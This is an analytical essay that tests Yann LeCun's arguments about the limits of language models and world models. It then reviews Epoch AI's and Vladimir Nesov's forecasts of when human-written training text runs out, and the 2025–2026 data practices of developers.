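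According to PPC Land, LeCun told the September 2025 seminar at New York University that language models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." He reasoned, as he had also argued at the World Economic Forum, that developers can influence a model's answers only through training, and an unusual enough prompt will take the model outside anything the training covered. In the March 2024 interview, he guessed that developers might cover 80% of the questions people ask. The remaining questions are endlessly varied, and he argues in the conversation with Manyika that paying experts to cover more of them becomes ridiculously expensive.

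Language models still state falsehoods, so the claim holds if "factual" means never wrong, a standard people also fail. If the claim means that language models can't become accurate enough for serious work, no one can score it until LeCun specifies an error rate and a kind of work. His proposed replacement would search for an output that satisfies built-in constraints, which might work well for a rule such as "do not move the arm through this space". Truth is harder to write as a constraint, because a program would need an independent way to check each statement.

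The same problem affects his 2026 forecast that there will be no "generalized reliable agentic systems" without world models. TNW, which reported the forecast, added that LeCun's company sells the alternative.

### Does a child see more data than a language model?

In his broadest argument for a limit on language models, LeCun compares the data that reaches a young child with the text used to train a model. Each eye's optic nerve has about a million fibres, and LeCun assumes each fibre carries about one byte a second, so both eyes together supply about two megabytes a second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. He compares the child's total with the training data of a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, at three bytes per token.

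Child: 16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Model: 30 × 10¹² × 3 = 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

LeCun's arithmetic is right. In his slides, he rounds the figures to 1.1 × 10¹⁴ for the child and 0.9 × 10¹⁴ for the language model, and concludes that the child has seen more data. He infers that no system will reach human-level intelligence by training on text alone.

The comparison used to favor the child much more. In March 2024 LeCun estimated that the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes a second and that the training text was 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which gave the child a lead of nearly 60 to 1. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* checked these figures and found an estimate for the nerves about ten times lower, close to the one LeCun now uses. That correction alone reduces the lead to about 6 to 1, and larger training sets reduce it further to about 1.3 to 1. The published Chinese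 translation from a September 2026 conference gives the number of waking hours as 60,000, which must be a slip because four years contain only about 35,000 hours in total.

A tie in bytes can't show that text is insufficient, because that depends on what the bytes contain, which a raw count doesn't measure. A child looking at a wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes, nearly all of it the same picture repeated. The *Highlights* post suggests that the real information content is probably orders of magnitude lower. If 1% of the visual data told the child anything new and the figure for text were 10%, the model would have received about eight times as much useful information as the child. Those percentages are illustrative, and plausible changes to them can reverse the result.

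LeCun's own theory of learning makes the byte count even harder to defend. He argues that most visual detail, such as the texture of a carpet, is unpredictable and that an intelligent system should discard it, which would mean discarding most of the 10¹⁴ bytes. Repetition could still be useful, since seeing the same objects from many angles may be how a child learns that they are solid and permanent. That theory is sensible, but it doesn't depend on comparing the amount of data in vision and text.

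Blind children pose another difficulty, because they grow up intelligent without the visual data. LeCun's answer is that touch has a similar bandwidth.

A better version of the argument concerns efficiency. According to LeCun, infants grasp at about nine months that unsupported objects fall. At two megabytes a second and the same average waking time, an infant of that age has received roughly 2 × 10¹³ bytes, about a quarter of the model's text. A child who learns so much physics from less raw data must be learning differently, or starting with more built in by evolution. LeCun thinks learning accounts for nearly all of this knowledge, at least in cats and people. Fridman suggested in the 2022 interview that LeCun was underrating evolution, and neither has measured how much learning and evolution each contribute.

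### Why video might need a different method

Developers could accept the sensory argument and train on video as well as text, and many already train on images and video. LeCun's case against language models therefore also requires that the method that works for text won't work for video.

A language model only has to give a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Nobody can list every possible next second of video, because the possibilities are practically infinite. LeCun's example is a camera panning across a room. A viewer can guess that more wall will appear, but not which painting hangs on it. A model that tries to predict every pixel uses its capacity on details that can't be determined from the earlier frames.

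His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder, Enc, turns each observation into a short list of numbers that describes it in abstract terms. A second network, P, takes the description of the present, together with an action where there is one, and predicts the description of what comes next. Training reduces the error

‖P(Enc(x), a) − Enc(y)‖²

where x is the present observation, a the action and y what actually followed. The system never has to reproduce the carpet, because the encoder can leave it out. But an encoder that gives the same description to everything makes the error zero and learns nothing, a failure that researchers call collapse. Training therefore needs an extra rule, for example one that forces the descriptions of different scenes to vary.

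Once trained, the system can search for the actions whose predicted result comes closest to a goal. It then takes the first action, observes what happened and plans again. Engineers have steered rockets this way since the 1960s, using equations written by hand. LeCun wants machines to learn the equivalent of those equations from video.

LeCun's argument against predicting pixels has weakened since he first made it. Diffusion models, which start with noise and remove it step by step, can produce a likely video without listing every possible one, and they now generate long, realistic clips. LeCun doubts that this teaches a system much about physics. 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, the Chinese translation of the September 2026 speech, opens by noting that video generators such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Genie are also called "world models", as are systems that build three-dimensional scenes or use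 physics simulators. If one of these other approaches prevails, LeCun will have been right that world models are needed but wrong about how to build them.

### What world models have done so far

The published results for LeCun's kind of world model are promising but small. In the September 2025 seminar he presented V-JEPA, which Meta trained on video. Its prediction errors rise sharply when a clip shows something physically impossible, which suggests it has learned some regularities in how objects behave. He also showed DINO-WM, which predicts how visual features will change after each of a robot's actions and uses those predictions to plan.

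Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, is the most useful test because it controlled real robot arms. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video, then on about 62 hours of recordings from robots. Given a picture of the desired result, it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in laboratories it had no data from, succeeding in 65% to 80% of attempts. This result required little robot data, which supports LeCun's view that watching video can replace much of the practice. However, picking up and placing an object is much simpler than clearing a table.

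LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. Smith (2025) described its aim as building systems that understand physics and keep a persistent memory. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), by June it had about a dozen staff and no product, and it expected its research to take years.

Two papers from LeCun's wider research circle appeared in late May 2026. One proved a formal result about JEPA, and the other tested current world models and found them brittle. According to Tech Times, JEPA's guarantees depend heavily on how developers train it. AMI Labs is only a few months old, so its lack of a product isn't evidence against LeCun's theory, but the company has yet to provide evidence for it. The best results still come from work at Meta.

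### Robots and cars

LeCun's favourite evidence in 2026 is that people still can't buy machines that do what children and teenagers learn quickly. A ten-year-old can clear a dinner table and fill a dishwasher almost without instruction, and a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Companies have billions of hours of driving data, yet no car has reached level 5, the industry's term for driving itself everywhere and in all conditions. In July 2026 he went further and called language models "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as video and industrial sensor readings, as quoted in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*.

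That last claim is too strong. In July 2023 Google DeepMind presented RT-2, a robot controller made from a model already trained on web text and images. The researchers wrote the arm's movements as tokens, so the model could produce actions the same way it produced words. In situations absent from its robot training, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, against 32% for an earlier controller without the web training. Knowledge from the web evidently helped the robot in unfamiliar situations.

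Later systems kept the pretrained model and changed how it produces movements. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed π0.5, which tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. It starts from a model trained on text and images, but a separate part of the network generates the continuous arm movements. LeCun could fairly cite that part as a concession that predicting tokens wasn't the best way to control the arm. The system also made mistakes and had learned from many human demonstrations of household tasks. LeCun objected to learning from demonstrations in the September 2026 speech, arguing that imitation takes huge amounts of data and works only for the demonstrated task. Tidying an unfamiliar home is some evidence against the second claim.

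Self-driving cars support LeCun's case less than he suggests. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities, though only within set areas, which makes them level 4. LeCun attributes their success to explicit models of the road that engineers built into them. This is a reasonable point in favour of world models in general, but LeCun wants machines to learn such models themselves.

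The lack of household robots is also evidence against every other existing method, including JEPA. Robots need hands that are strong, cheap and sensitive, and they have far less recorded experience to learn from than chatbots do. Either problem could delay household robots even if language models were perfectly suited to the job. LeCun's evidence would be much stronger if a world model were already doing housework that systems built on language models could not do.

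### Has the claim narrowed?

In the September 2026 speech, LeCun accepted that AI can write code, do mathematics and win mathematical olympiads, and that it has a very basic sort of common sense. In Seoul the following month, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said that language models excel at programming and mathematics because those involve predictable sequences, whereas the real world is much less predictable.

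LeCun had already described this limit in the 2022 interview, when he explained that a model can list probabilities for words but not for video, and said that nobody knew how to solve the problem properly. In July 2023, he showed a slide at MIT stating that generative prediction "only works for text and other discrete modalities" (LeCun, 2023). He has also long granted that language models could pass the bar exam.

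LeCun's position has narrowed to the part that was always best supported. His 2022 forecast about the table concerned a question asked and answered in words, so difficulties with video couldn't explain why a model would fail it. His claim that language models can't reason also went well beyond continuous data. Those claims have failed or now depend on a restrictive definition, while his claim about noisy physical signals remains open.

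LeCun's debate with Adam Brown, a physicist and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, shows that the two sides now disagree little about the facts. The Decoder reports that Brown compared training to evolution, in which a simple rule applied at enormous scale produced complex abilities that nobody designed. Brown cited olympiad problems that models had solved without having seen them in training, and studies that found internal pathways for mathematics that nobody had programmed. He saw no sign that progress was levelling off as data and computing power increased. LeCun responded with the examples of the child and the dishwasher, and with the difficulty of predicting video.

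Brown's evidence shows that predicting text can produce general methods for solving problems, which LeCun had earlier denied. It doesn't show that those methods extend to controlling a robot's body in an untidy kitchen. Brown and LeCun disagree mainly about whether more of the same training will produce that ability. If a robot run by a language model learned an unfamiliar household task after one or two demonstrations, that would be strong evidence for Brown. The best evidence for LeCun would be a robot run by a world model doing so first.

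## How did researchers calculate when human-written text would run out?

LeCun's objections would apply even if developers had unlimited text. Other forecasters worried that the text would run out. They estimated how much usable text people had written, projected how much the largest training runs would need each year, and calculated the year when demand would exceed supply.

### The warnings of 2022

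DeepMind published its Chinchilla results in March 2022. In July the blogger nostalgebraist argued in the essay *chinchilla's wild implications* that a lack of text would soon hold language models back. According to Villalobos and colleagues, the essay estimated that there was only enough good text to train a model 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla. Such a model would have 112 billion parameters and, at 20 tokens per parameter, need about 2.2 trillion tokens.

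Epoch AI then estimated when the text would run out. In November 2022, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues summarised the first version of the group's forecast in *Will we run out of ML data?* They counted text in words and divided it into high and low quality. High-quality text had passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review, a newspaper's editing or upvotes from many readers.

The researchers estimated the stock of high-quality text indirectly. They first added up digitised books, scientific papers and public code, which came to between 1.5 and 7 trillion words. Such sources made up roughly 30% to 50% of the text in the datasets behind well-known models, and the rest was mostly scraped from the web. Assuming that developers would keep to the same mix, the researchers put the total stock of high-quality text at about 9 trillion words.

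Low-quality text included everything else people write online. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount in five ways, such as multiplying the number of internet users by the words each writes in a year. Together, the five methods gave a range of about 70 trillion to 70,000 trillion words. The researchers thought a single rich company such as Google could very likely get 100 trillion. Reaching 10,000 trillion would take a worldwide effort to record all text messages, phone calls and video meetings.

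Researchers projected the demand for training text in two ways. The first extended the past growth of training sets, which had doubled about every 16 months and reached 2 trillion words. The second started from expected computing budgets and used the Chinchilla law to calculate how much text each budget would require.

| Type of data | Estimated stock in 2022 | Exhausted if past growth continues | Exhausted on projected computing budgets |
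|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 4.6 to 17 trillion words | 2024 (2023–2025) | 2024 (2023–2025) |
| Low-quality text | 70 to 70,000 trillion words | 2032 (2028–2039) | 2040 (2034–2048) |
| Images | 8 to 23 trillion images | 2046 (2037–2062) | 2038 (2032–2049) |

The years in brackets are 90% intervals. The group was less confident about images, having spent less time on them.

### Counting the text again in 2024

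The 2024 version counts tokens and starts from raw text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, holds about 130 trillion tokens, and that the indexed web, the pages search engines can find, holds about 510 trillion. Their estimate for the whole web, including closed platforms such as Facebook and messaging services such as WhatsApp, is about 3,100 trillion.

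The forecast uses the indexed web and leaves out private messages, because training on them would violate the senders' privacy and invite lawsuits, and because rival companies each hold only some of them. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that even if one developer could use all the messages, they would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

Much of the 510 trillion isn't worth using, so Villalobos and colleagues kept between 10% and 40% of it. They then multiplied the result by two to five, because a developer can train on the same text several times. They based this adjustment on a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, which showed that a model learns about as much from four passes over a dataset as from four times as much fresh text, though further passes soon help much less.

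The low ends of these ranges, 10% and two passes, give 102 trillion tokens, and the high ends, 40% and five passes, give 1,020 trillion. The published 90% interval is almost the same, from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, with a central estimate of 300 trillion.

### When demand catches up

Training sets had been growing by a factor of 2.4 each year. In 2024, Meta reported using up to 15 trillion tokens to train Llama 3. At that growth rate, a training set would reach 300 trillion tokens about three and a half years later, in late 2027. Usable web text grows by less than 10% a year, according to Nature (2024), so new writing would delay that date by five months at most.

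The projection from computing budgets combines the cost formula, C ≈ 6ND, with the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Putting N = D/20 into the formula and solving for the number of training tokens, D, gives

D = √(20C/6)

Villalobos and colleagues expected the largest training run to reach about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028. It would need

D = √(20 × 5 × 10²⁸ / 6) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁴

or about 400 trillion tokens. The central estimate of 300 trillion would be enough for a run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The difference matters little, because training computation was growing about fourfold a year, according to the Associated Press story by O'Brien (2024), *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out of human-written*. At that pace the larger run comes only about five months after the smaller one.

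Villalobos and colleagues combined both projections and got a median year of 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. That interval has only just begun, and 2028 is still more than a year away.

These dates assume 20 tokens per parameter, and developers were already using many more. The version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters had more than 200. If a developer uses k times the standard ratio, the formula becomes

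D = √(20kC/6)

and the need for text grows with the square root of k. Five times the standard ratio multiplies the need by 2.2, or about one year's growth, and Villalobos and colleagues accordingly move the date to 2027. At 100 times the ratio, the need is ten times larger and the date is 2025. They found that a company seeking the highest profit might go that far, depending on how much more people would use a better model.

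### Why the date moved by four years

In the 2022 version, the group predicted that high-quality text would run out around the middle of 2024. It withdrew that date in a revised forecast published on 6 June 2024. The new median is well outside the old 90% interval.

Nearly all of the change came from higher estimates of the supply of text. In 2022 the group had assumed that developers needed a fixed share of books, papers and other curated sources. Penedo and colleagues found in 2023 that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections. Web pages are far more plentiful, so counting them raised the estimate of high-quality text about fivefold. Allowing for training on the same text more than once raised it by another two to five times.

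The estimate rose from about 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion. With demand growing 2.4 times a year, a stock thirty times larger lasts 3.9 years longer, which moves the date from 2024 to 2028. The interval given in 2022 was narrow because it covered only uncertainty about how much text met one definition of quality, not the possibility that the definition was wrong.

The same arithmetic shows how much each assumption affects the later forecast. The figures below start from 15 trillion tokens in 2024, a stock of 300 trillion and growth of 2.4 times a year.

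| Change in one assumption | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| The stock is ten times larger | 2.6 years later |
| 40% of the web is worth using instead of 10% | 1.6 years later |
| Five useful passes instead of two | 1 year later |
| Five times as many tokens per parameter | 0.9 years earlier |
| Demand grows 1.5 times a year instead of 2.4 | 4 years later |

Because demand for text grows exponentially, even a large error in the estimated stock of text shifts the date by only a few years. Villalobos told Nature that ten times more text "only buys you around three years of scaling". Longpre and colleagues, who audit training datasets, found that by 2024 websites had barred crawlers from 20% to 33% of the tokens in the best and most used web sources, up from less than 3% a year earlier. But even losing a third of the whole stock would bring the date forward by less than six months.

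The assumed growth rate of training datasets has the largest effect on the projected date. It is also the assumption most likely to fail as that date approaches, because developers who find good text scarce will probably spend their money on something else. They might then never use up the stock of text, and the forecast would remain untested.

### What the authors expected to happen

The date is an estimate of when a training run would need all the useful public text, not of when AI progress would slow. Epoch AI's researchers were fairly optimistic about progress after that point. In 2022 they called their assumptions "unrealistic" because the forecast left out any major gain in data efficiency. Villalobos and colleagues put the chance that a lack of training data would significantly slow the growth of training computation by 2040 at about 20%. That figure was an informed guess made separately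 from the model, by polling some members of their team and taking the geometric mean of the answers.

In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues concluded that AI developers would probably overcome the shortage. One reason was that better training methods were cutting the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a wide margin of error. Some of that gain came from learning more from the same text. Nobody knew how much, but it might be enough to offset the shortage.

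Developers could also keep improving models for a while on a fixed amount of text by making the models larger. Using a simple version of the Chinchilla law, Villalobos and colleagues found that this could bring gains equal to those from up to a hundredfold increase in computation, after which the models would stop improving. They wrote that progress beyond 2030 would need new methods, such as training on text written by models or on other kinds of data. They expected companies to spend more on developing these methods as text grew scarce, and to succeed.

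The forecast is much weaker on other sources of data than on its count of tokens. The researchers admitted that their arguments about these sources were mostly qualitative, and that model-written text had reliably helped only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. A later estimate by Epoch AI, which also covered images, video and sound, found the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens available by 2030, enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The top of the FLOP range is more than 3,000 times the bottom, so the estimate depends mostly on how useful the other data turn out to be.

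### How the press reported it

Newspapers and magazines mostly reported the dates correctly but gave less space to the conditions attached to them. O'Brien's story opened with the warning that systems like ChatGPT "could soon run out of what keeps making them smarter". It quoted an outside researcher who doubted that models need to keep growing, but omitted the authors' view that developers would probably overcome the shortage. Some of the alarm came from Tamay Besiroglu, one of the authors, who told O'Brien that there was "a serious bottleneck" and that companies short of data could no longer scale up their models efficiently.

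Nature wrote of a "data crash" in 2028 and a "crisis point", and said AI was likely to run out of training data in about four years. The same article describes ways around the problem at length and quotes Villalobos: "I don't think anyone is panicking at the large AI companies." Fortune (2025) gave the range as 2028 to 2032, which makes 2028, the median year, look like the earliest possible one. The Conversation's headline about the 2022 version warned that data could run out by 2026, a date that applied only to high-quality text.

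None of these articles predicted that AI would stop improving, but a reader who saw only the headlines could easily have thought so, because "running out of data" sounds like running out of fuel. Training a model on text doesn't use the text up, so a developer who has used all of it can use it again for the next model and loses only the gain that more text would have brought.

### What builders said at the time

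Dario Amodei gave the clearest number in 2023, when he estimated a 10% chance of stagnation for lack of data. Villalobos and colleagues cite the estimate to the journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, who had Amodei as a guest on their podcast that July (*Dario Amodei, C.E.O. of Anthropic, on the Paradoxes of A.I. Safety*, The New York Times, 2023). The estimate as reported has no end date, so it is hard to compare with the 20% chance of a significant slowdown by 2040 that Epoch AI's staff had given.

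Amodei explained a little more a few weeks later, in an interview with the podcaster Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. He said that the field, looked at "very naively", was not far from running out of data. But he guessed that this would not block progress, because there were many sources of data and many ways to generate more. He said he shouldn't go into the details, so outsiders could not check his reasons, and his company's plans depended on his being right. He mentioned running out of computing power as another practical risk and said he wouldn't bet on either. He thought it very unlikely that the scaling laws themselves would stop working.

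Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was less sure about the substitutes. In May 2024 he told a United Nations event that OpenAI had experimented with generating large amounts of training text. But O'Brien reports that Altman thought it would be "very strange" if the best way to train a model were to produce a quadrillion tokens and feed them back in. Altman thought developers needed high-quality data, whether people or models had written it.

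Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference in December 2024 that the field had reached "peak data". Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, claimed in January 2025 that human-written data had run out in 2024, the year Epoch AI had originally given for high-quality text. But on the revised count, the largest known training sets were still a small fraction of the stock of useful text. Musk's claim could be true only under a much stricter definition of useful text.

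### How large a training run would be too large?

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, asked how much computation a training run could use before the shortage hurt it. This avoids having to guess how fast budgets will grow. In Nesov's *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* (2024), the starting point is 100 trillion tokens of useful text, repeated 20 times, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁵. With 150 tokens per parameter, the best model for that much text has about 13 trillion parameters, and training it costs

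C = 6 × 13 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP

or nearly 10,000 times the computation behind GPT-4. On the chips due in 2025, Nesov estimated, such a run would need a system costing about $800 billion.

The figure of 150 is uncertain. If the best amount of text grows with computation C as Cᵇ, the best ratio of tokens to parameters grows as C²ᵇ⁻¹, and it stays at 20 only when b is 0.5. Different developers had measured values of b from 0.47 to 0.59. For a training run the size of the largest Llama 3 model, those values imply ratios from 12 to 154 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI was also applying the ratio from DeepMind's experiments, which had used up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, to a run more than ten million times larger.

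By spring 2025 Nesov had a reason to expect a shortage at a smaller size. Many of the largest models are sparse, which means that they use only some of their parameters for each token. This saves computation, but according to a study from January 2025 a sparse model needs more text for each parameter it uses. If it uses one parameter in 32, the best ratio is about six times that of an ordinary model. Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) multiplies six by the 40 tokens per parameter that Meta had measured for Llama 3, which gives 240. Putting 240 in place of 20 in Epoch AI's formula gives

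D = √(240C/6) = √(40C)

A training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which Nesov thought possible in 2026, would then need 400 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's formula gives that amount only for a run with about twelve times as much computing power. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which Nesov expected in 2028 or 2029, would need 1,400 trillion tokens, and Nesov wrote that the approach "completely breaks down" at that point. A developer could train on the same 100 trillion tokens 14 times, but Nesov doubted that this would work well and thought the computing power would probably go to other uses, such as training on video.

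Nesov forecast a slowdown, and the shortage of text was only part of the reason. He thought spending on computing power could not keep growing at the same rate past about 2029 unless AI became a huge commercial success. Training computation would then grow by a factor of about 1.4 a year instead of 3.55, just as unused text was running out.

The estimate depends heavily on how many times a developer can usefully repeat text. Under the sparse-model formula, five passes over 100 trillion tokens are enough for a run of about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and 20 passes for one of 10²⁹. That is a sixteenfold difference, or about two years of growth at the recent pace. The 2023 experiments on repetition used datasets of less than a trillion tokens. One reader of Nesov's post objected that a dataset of tens of trillions of tokens already contains the same ideas many times in different words, so training on it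 again might help much less.

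## What did developers do as unused text became scarce?

Developers have published two more years of figures since Epoch AI made its projection. If training sets grew 2.4 times a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024, they would reach about 36 trillion in 2025 and 86 trillion in 2026.

### Training sets since Llama 3

The projection for 2025 was almost exactly right. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as it used for the previous generation, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Meta reported about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout in spring 2025, though that count includes images.

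In 2026 the disclosed figures fell well short. DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens for the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Z.ai used 28.5 trillion for GLM-5, up from 23 trillion for GLM-4.5, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. Moonshot AI made Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi K2 on another 15 trillion tokens of text and other media (SiliconANGLE, 2026), bringing the total to about 30 trillion. The largest disclosed training set has therefore grown by a factor of roughly 1.5 or 1.6 a year since 2024. If all demand had grown that slowly, Epoch AI's date would be about four years later.

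However, these developers do not have the largest budgets. The table estimates the training compute of some of their models using the formula C ≈ 6ND, counting only the parameters a model uses on each token. The figures for GLM-4.5 come from the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a public list of such disclosures. Those for Trinity Large, a model from the American company Arcee AI, come from the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

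| Model | Year | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-4.5 | 2025 | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
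| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

Every later model in the table took less computation than Llama 3 did in 2024. Their developers may have stopped at 33 trillion tokens because they were short of chips. If so, the slower growth is weak evidence about the supply of text.

Token counts are also rough. Motif 3, a Korean model, was trained on 12.5 trillion tokens as counted by its own tokenizer. *Motif 3* (2026) equates this to more than 15 trillion by other developers' methods. Developers often report every token processed, but Epoch AI's data count each example once, however often it is used in training, according to Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens include trillions generated by other models, so the human-written part is smaller.

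OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the size of their training sets. Their documentation lists the kinds of data used, such as public web pages, licensed material, users' conversations and model-written text, but not how much of each. European law requires a public summary of training data, but the top category for text in the official template is "more than 10 trillion tokens", which Llama 3 would already have reached.

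Outsiders are left with guesses. Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, supposes that the strongest models of 2026 use about a trillion parameters per token and took about 10²⁷ FLOP to train. The cost formula then gives

D = 10²⁷ / (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁴

or 170 trillion tokens, including any repeats. That is five times DeepSeek's figure and twice the projection for 2026. It is still less than Nesov had expected in *Slowdown After 2028*, where a run four times larger would have needed more text than the whole of Common Crawl, which that post put at about 240 trillion tokens before filtering. If the newer guess is anywhere near right, the disclosed figures are a poor guide to demand at the frontier.

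### Finding and buying more human text

Some of the growth came from text that earlier training sets had missed. Web crawls gather PDF files, but developers used to skip most of them because pages with columns, footnotes and equations are hard to turn into clean text. Alibaba trained an image-reading model to transcribe PDFs and used a second model to clean up the results, which yielded trillions of tokens. It also expanded its language coverage from 29 languages to 119. In 2025 the AI company Hugging Face released an open set of 3 trillion tokens from PDFs, about a fifth as many as Llama 3 was trained on.

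Books are another source of text. Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion over roughly 500,000 pirated books. At about 100,000 tokens a book, those 500,000 hold about 50 billion tokens, or 0.15% of what DeepSeek used for its larger model. Ten million books would supply a trillion tokens. Books may be far more useful per token than web pages, but they can't keep a training set growing 2.4-fold a year.

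Licensed news and forum posts are more useful for their quality and freshness than for their volume. OpenAI signed agreements with the Associated Press, the Financial Times and News Corp. The Wall Street Journal valued the News Corp agreement at more than $250 million over five years. Google agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year. Companies also use private data. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train on the chats of consumers who did not opt out.

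Commissioned writing is too expensive to replace the web. If a writer earns $50 an hour and produces 1,000 words, or about 1,330 tokens, in that time, a trillion tokens would take about 750 million hours and cost about $37.5 billion. Developers pay experts mostly for post-training, where a few thousand well-made problems can be useful. LeCun's complaint that expert data costs too much is correct if experts have to write out everything a model should know, but developers don't use them that way.

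Publishers have continued to close their sites to crawlers, a trend that Longpre and colleagues had measured by 2024. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Blocking does not remove the copies that companies already hold, and some crawlers ignore requests to stay away. It mainly deprives developers of new writing, and it gives publishers access to sell. Established companies with old archives and money for licences lose less than newcomers.

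### Reading the same text again

The cheapest response is to train on the same text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues, whose 2023 study lies behind Epoch AI's allowance for repetition, trained models of up to 9 billion parameters and fitted a formula for what the repeats are worth. If U is the number of different tokens and R the number of extra passes after the first, the fresh text that would have taught the model as much is about

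D′ = U + U × 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))

Each extra pass over the same text adds a little less than the one before. Four passes are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text, ten are worth 7.8 times, and 20 are worth 12 times. No number of passes is worth more than about 16 times. The 20 passes in Nesov's 2024 calculation would therefore use 20 times the compute of a single pass for the benefit of 12 times as much text.

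Developers already routinely repeat training text where it is scarce. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a Brazilian Portuguese model whose developers had 20 billion tokens after cleaning and trained on them about twice, citing the rule that up to four passes over the same text do almost no harm.

The 2023 formula describes training with standard settings, which later work changed. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford studied how low the loss could go with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. With standard settings, more passes and larger models eventually raised the loss, because the models memorised their training text. They found that weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising, worked best at 30 times its usual strength. With that change, the loss kept falling as models grew.

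They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which lowered the loss further. The baseline needed 5.17 times as much text as the combined method. Running many models for every answer would take a lot of computing power, so they trained one small model to imitate the group. It was one-eighth the size of the group and kept 83% of the benefit from averaging.

If frontier models needed only a fifth as much training text, a shortage would come nearly two years later at the old growth rate. But Kim and colleagues measured the fivefold saving on 200 million tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth of DeepSeek's training set. Their claim that it persists with more text relies on a fitted curve.

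Training on repeated text also faces a practical obstacle, because a model has to process batches of text one after another, adjusting its parameters after each. Thousands of chips can share the work on one batch, but they cannot work on successive batches at the same time. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) shows that batch size strongly affects how much a model can get out of repeated text, and that the best result can take so many successive adjustments that no developer would wait for it, even with extra chips. Its experiments stop at 1.5 billion parameters and 3 billion tokens. They also leave out sparse models, which are most of the entries in the table above and which the paper identifies as most likely to change its conclusions.

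### Choosing better text

Developers can also get more from each token by choosing what to train on. Alibaba had models label more than 30 trillion tokens by subject, educational value and safety, and used small trial models to work out the best mixture. SK Telecom, a Korean company, trained its A.X K2 model on about 8.2 trillion tokens and got better results than with its predecessor, which was trained on roughly 10 trillion. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) credits the improvement to the company's data processing.

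Developers often change a model's data, design and training settings all at once, so it is hard to tell from finished models how much of the progress in pretraining came from better data. To separate the effect of data from the rest, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published model recipe (the design and training settings) and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The earliest collection, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, collections such as UltraFineWeb were drawn from scrapes of the whole web, with a trained classifier picking the pages most likely to improve a model.

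They then trained models on combinations of recipes and texts from different years, at several levels of compute up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The training texts differed too much for loss to be a fair measure, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. They repeated runs with different random starts to reduce noise.

At the largest model size, six years of better data improved scores as much as using 12.0 times the computation, or about 1.5 times a year. Six years of better recipes were equivalent to 3.7 times the computation, or about 1.25 times a year. A fixed effect for each recipe plus one for each text collection explained 88% of the variation in scores, so new text helped old recipes about as much as new ones.

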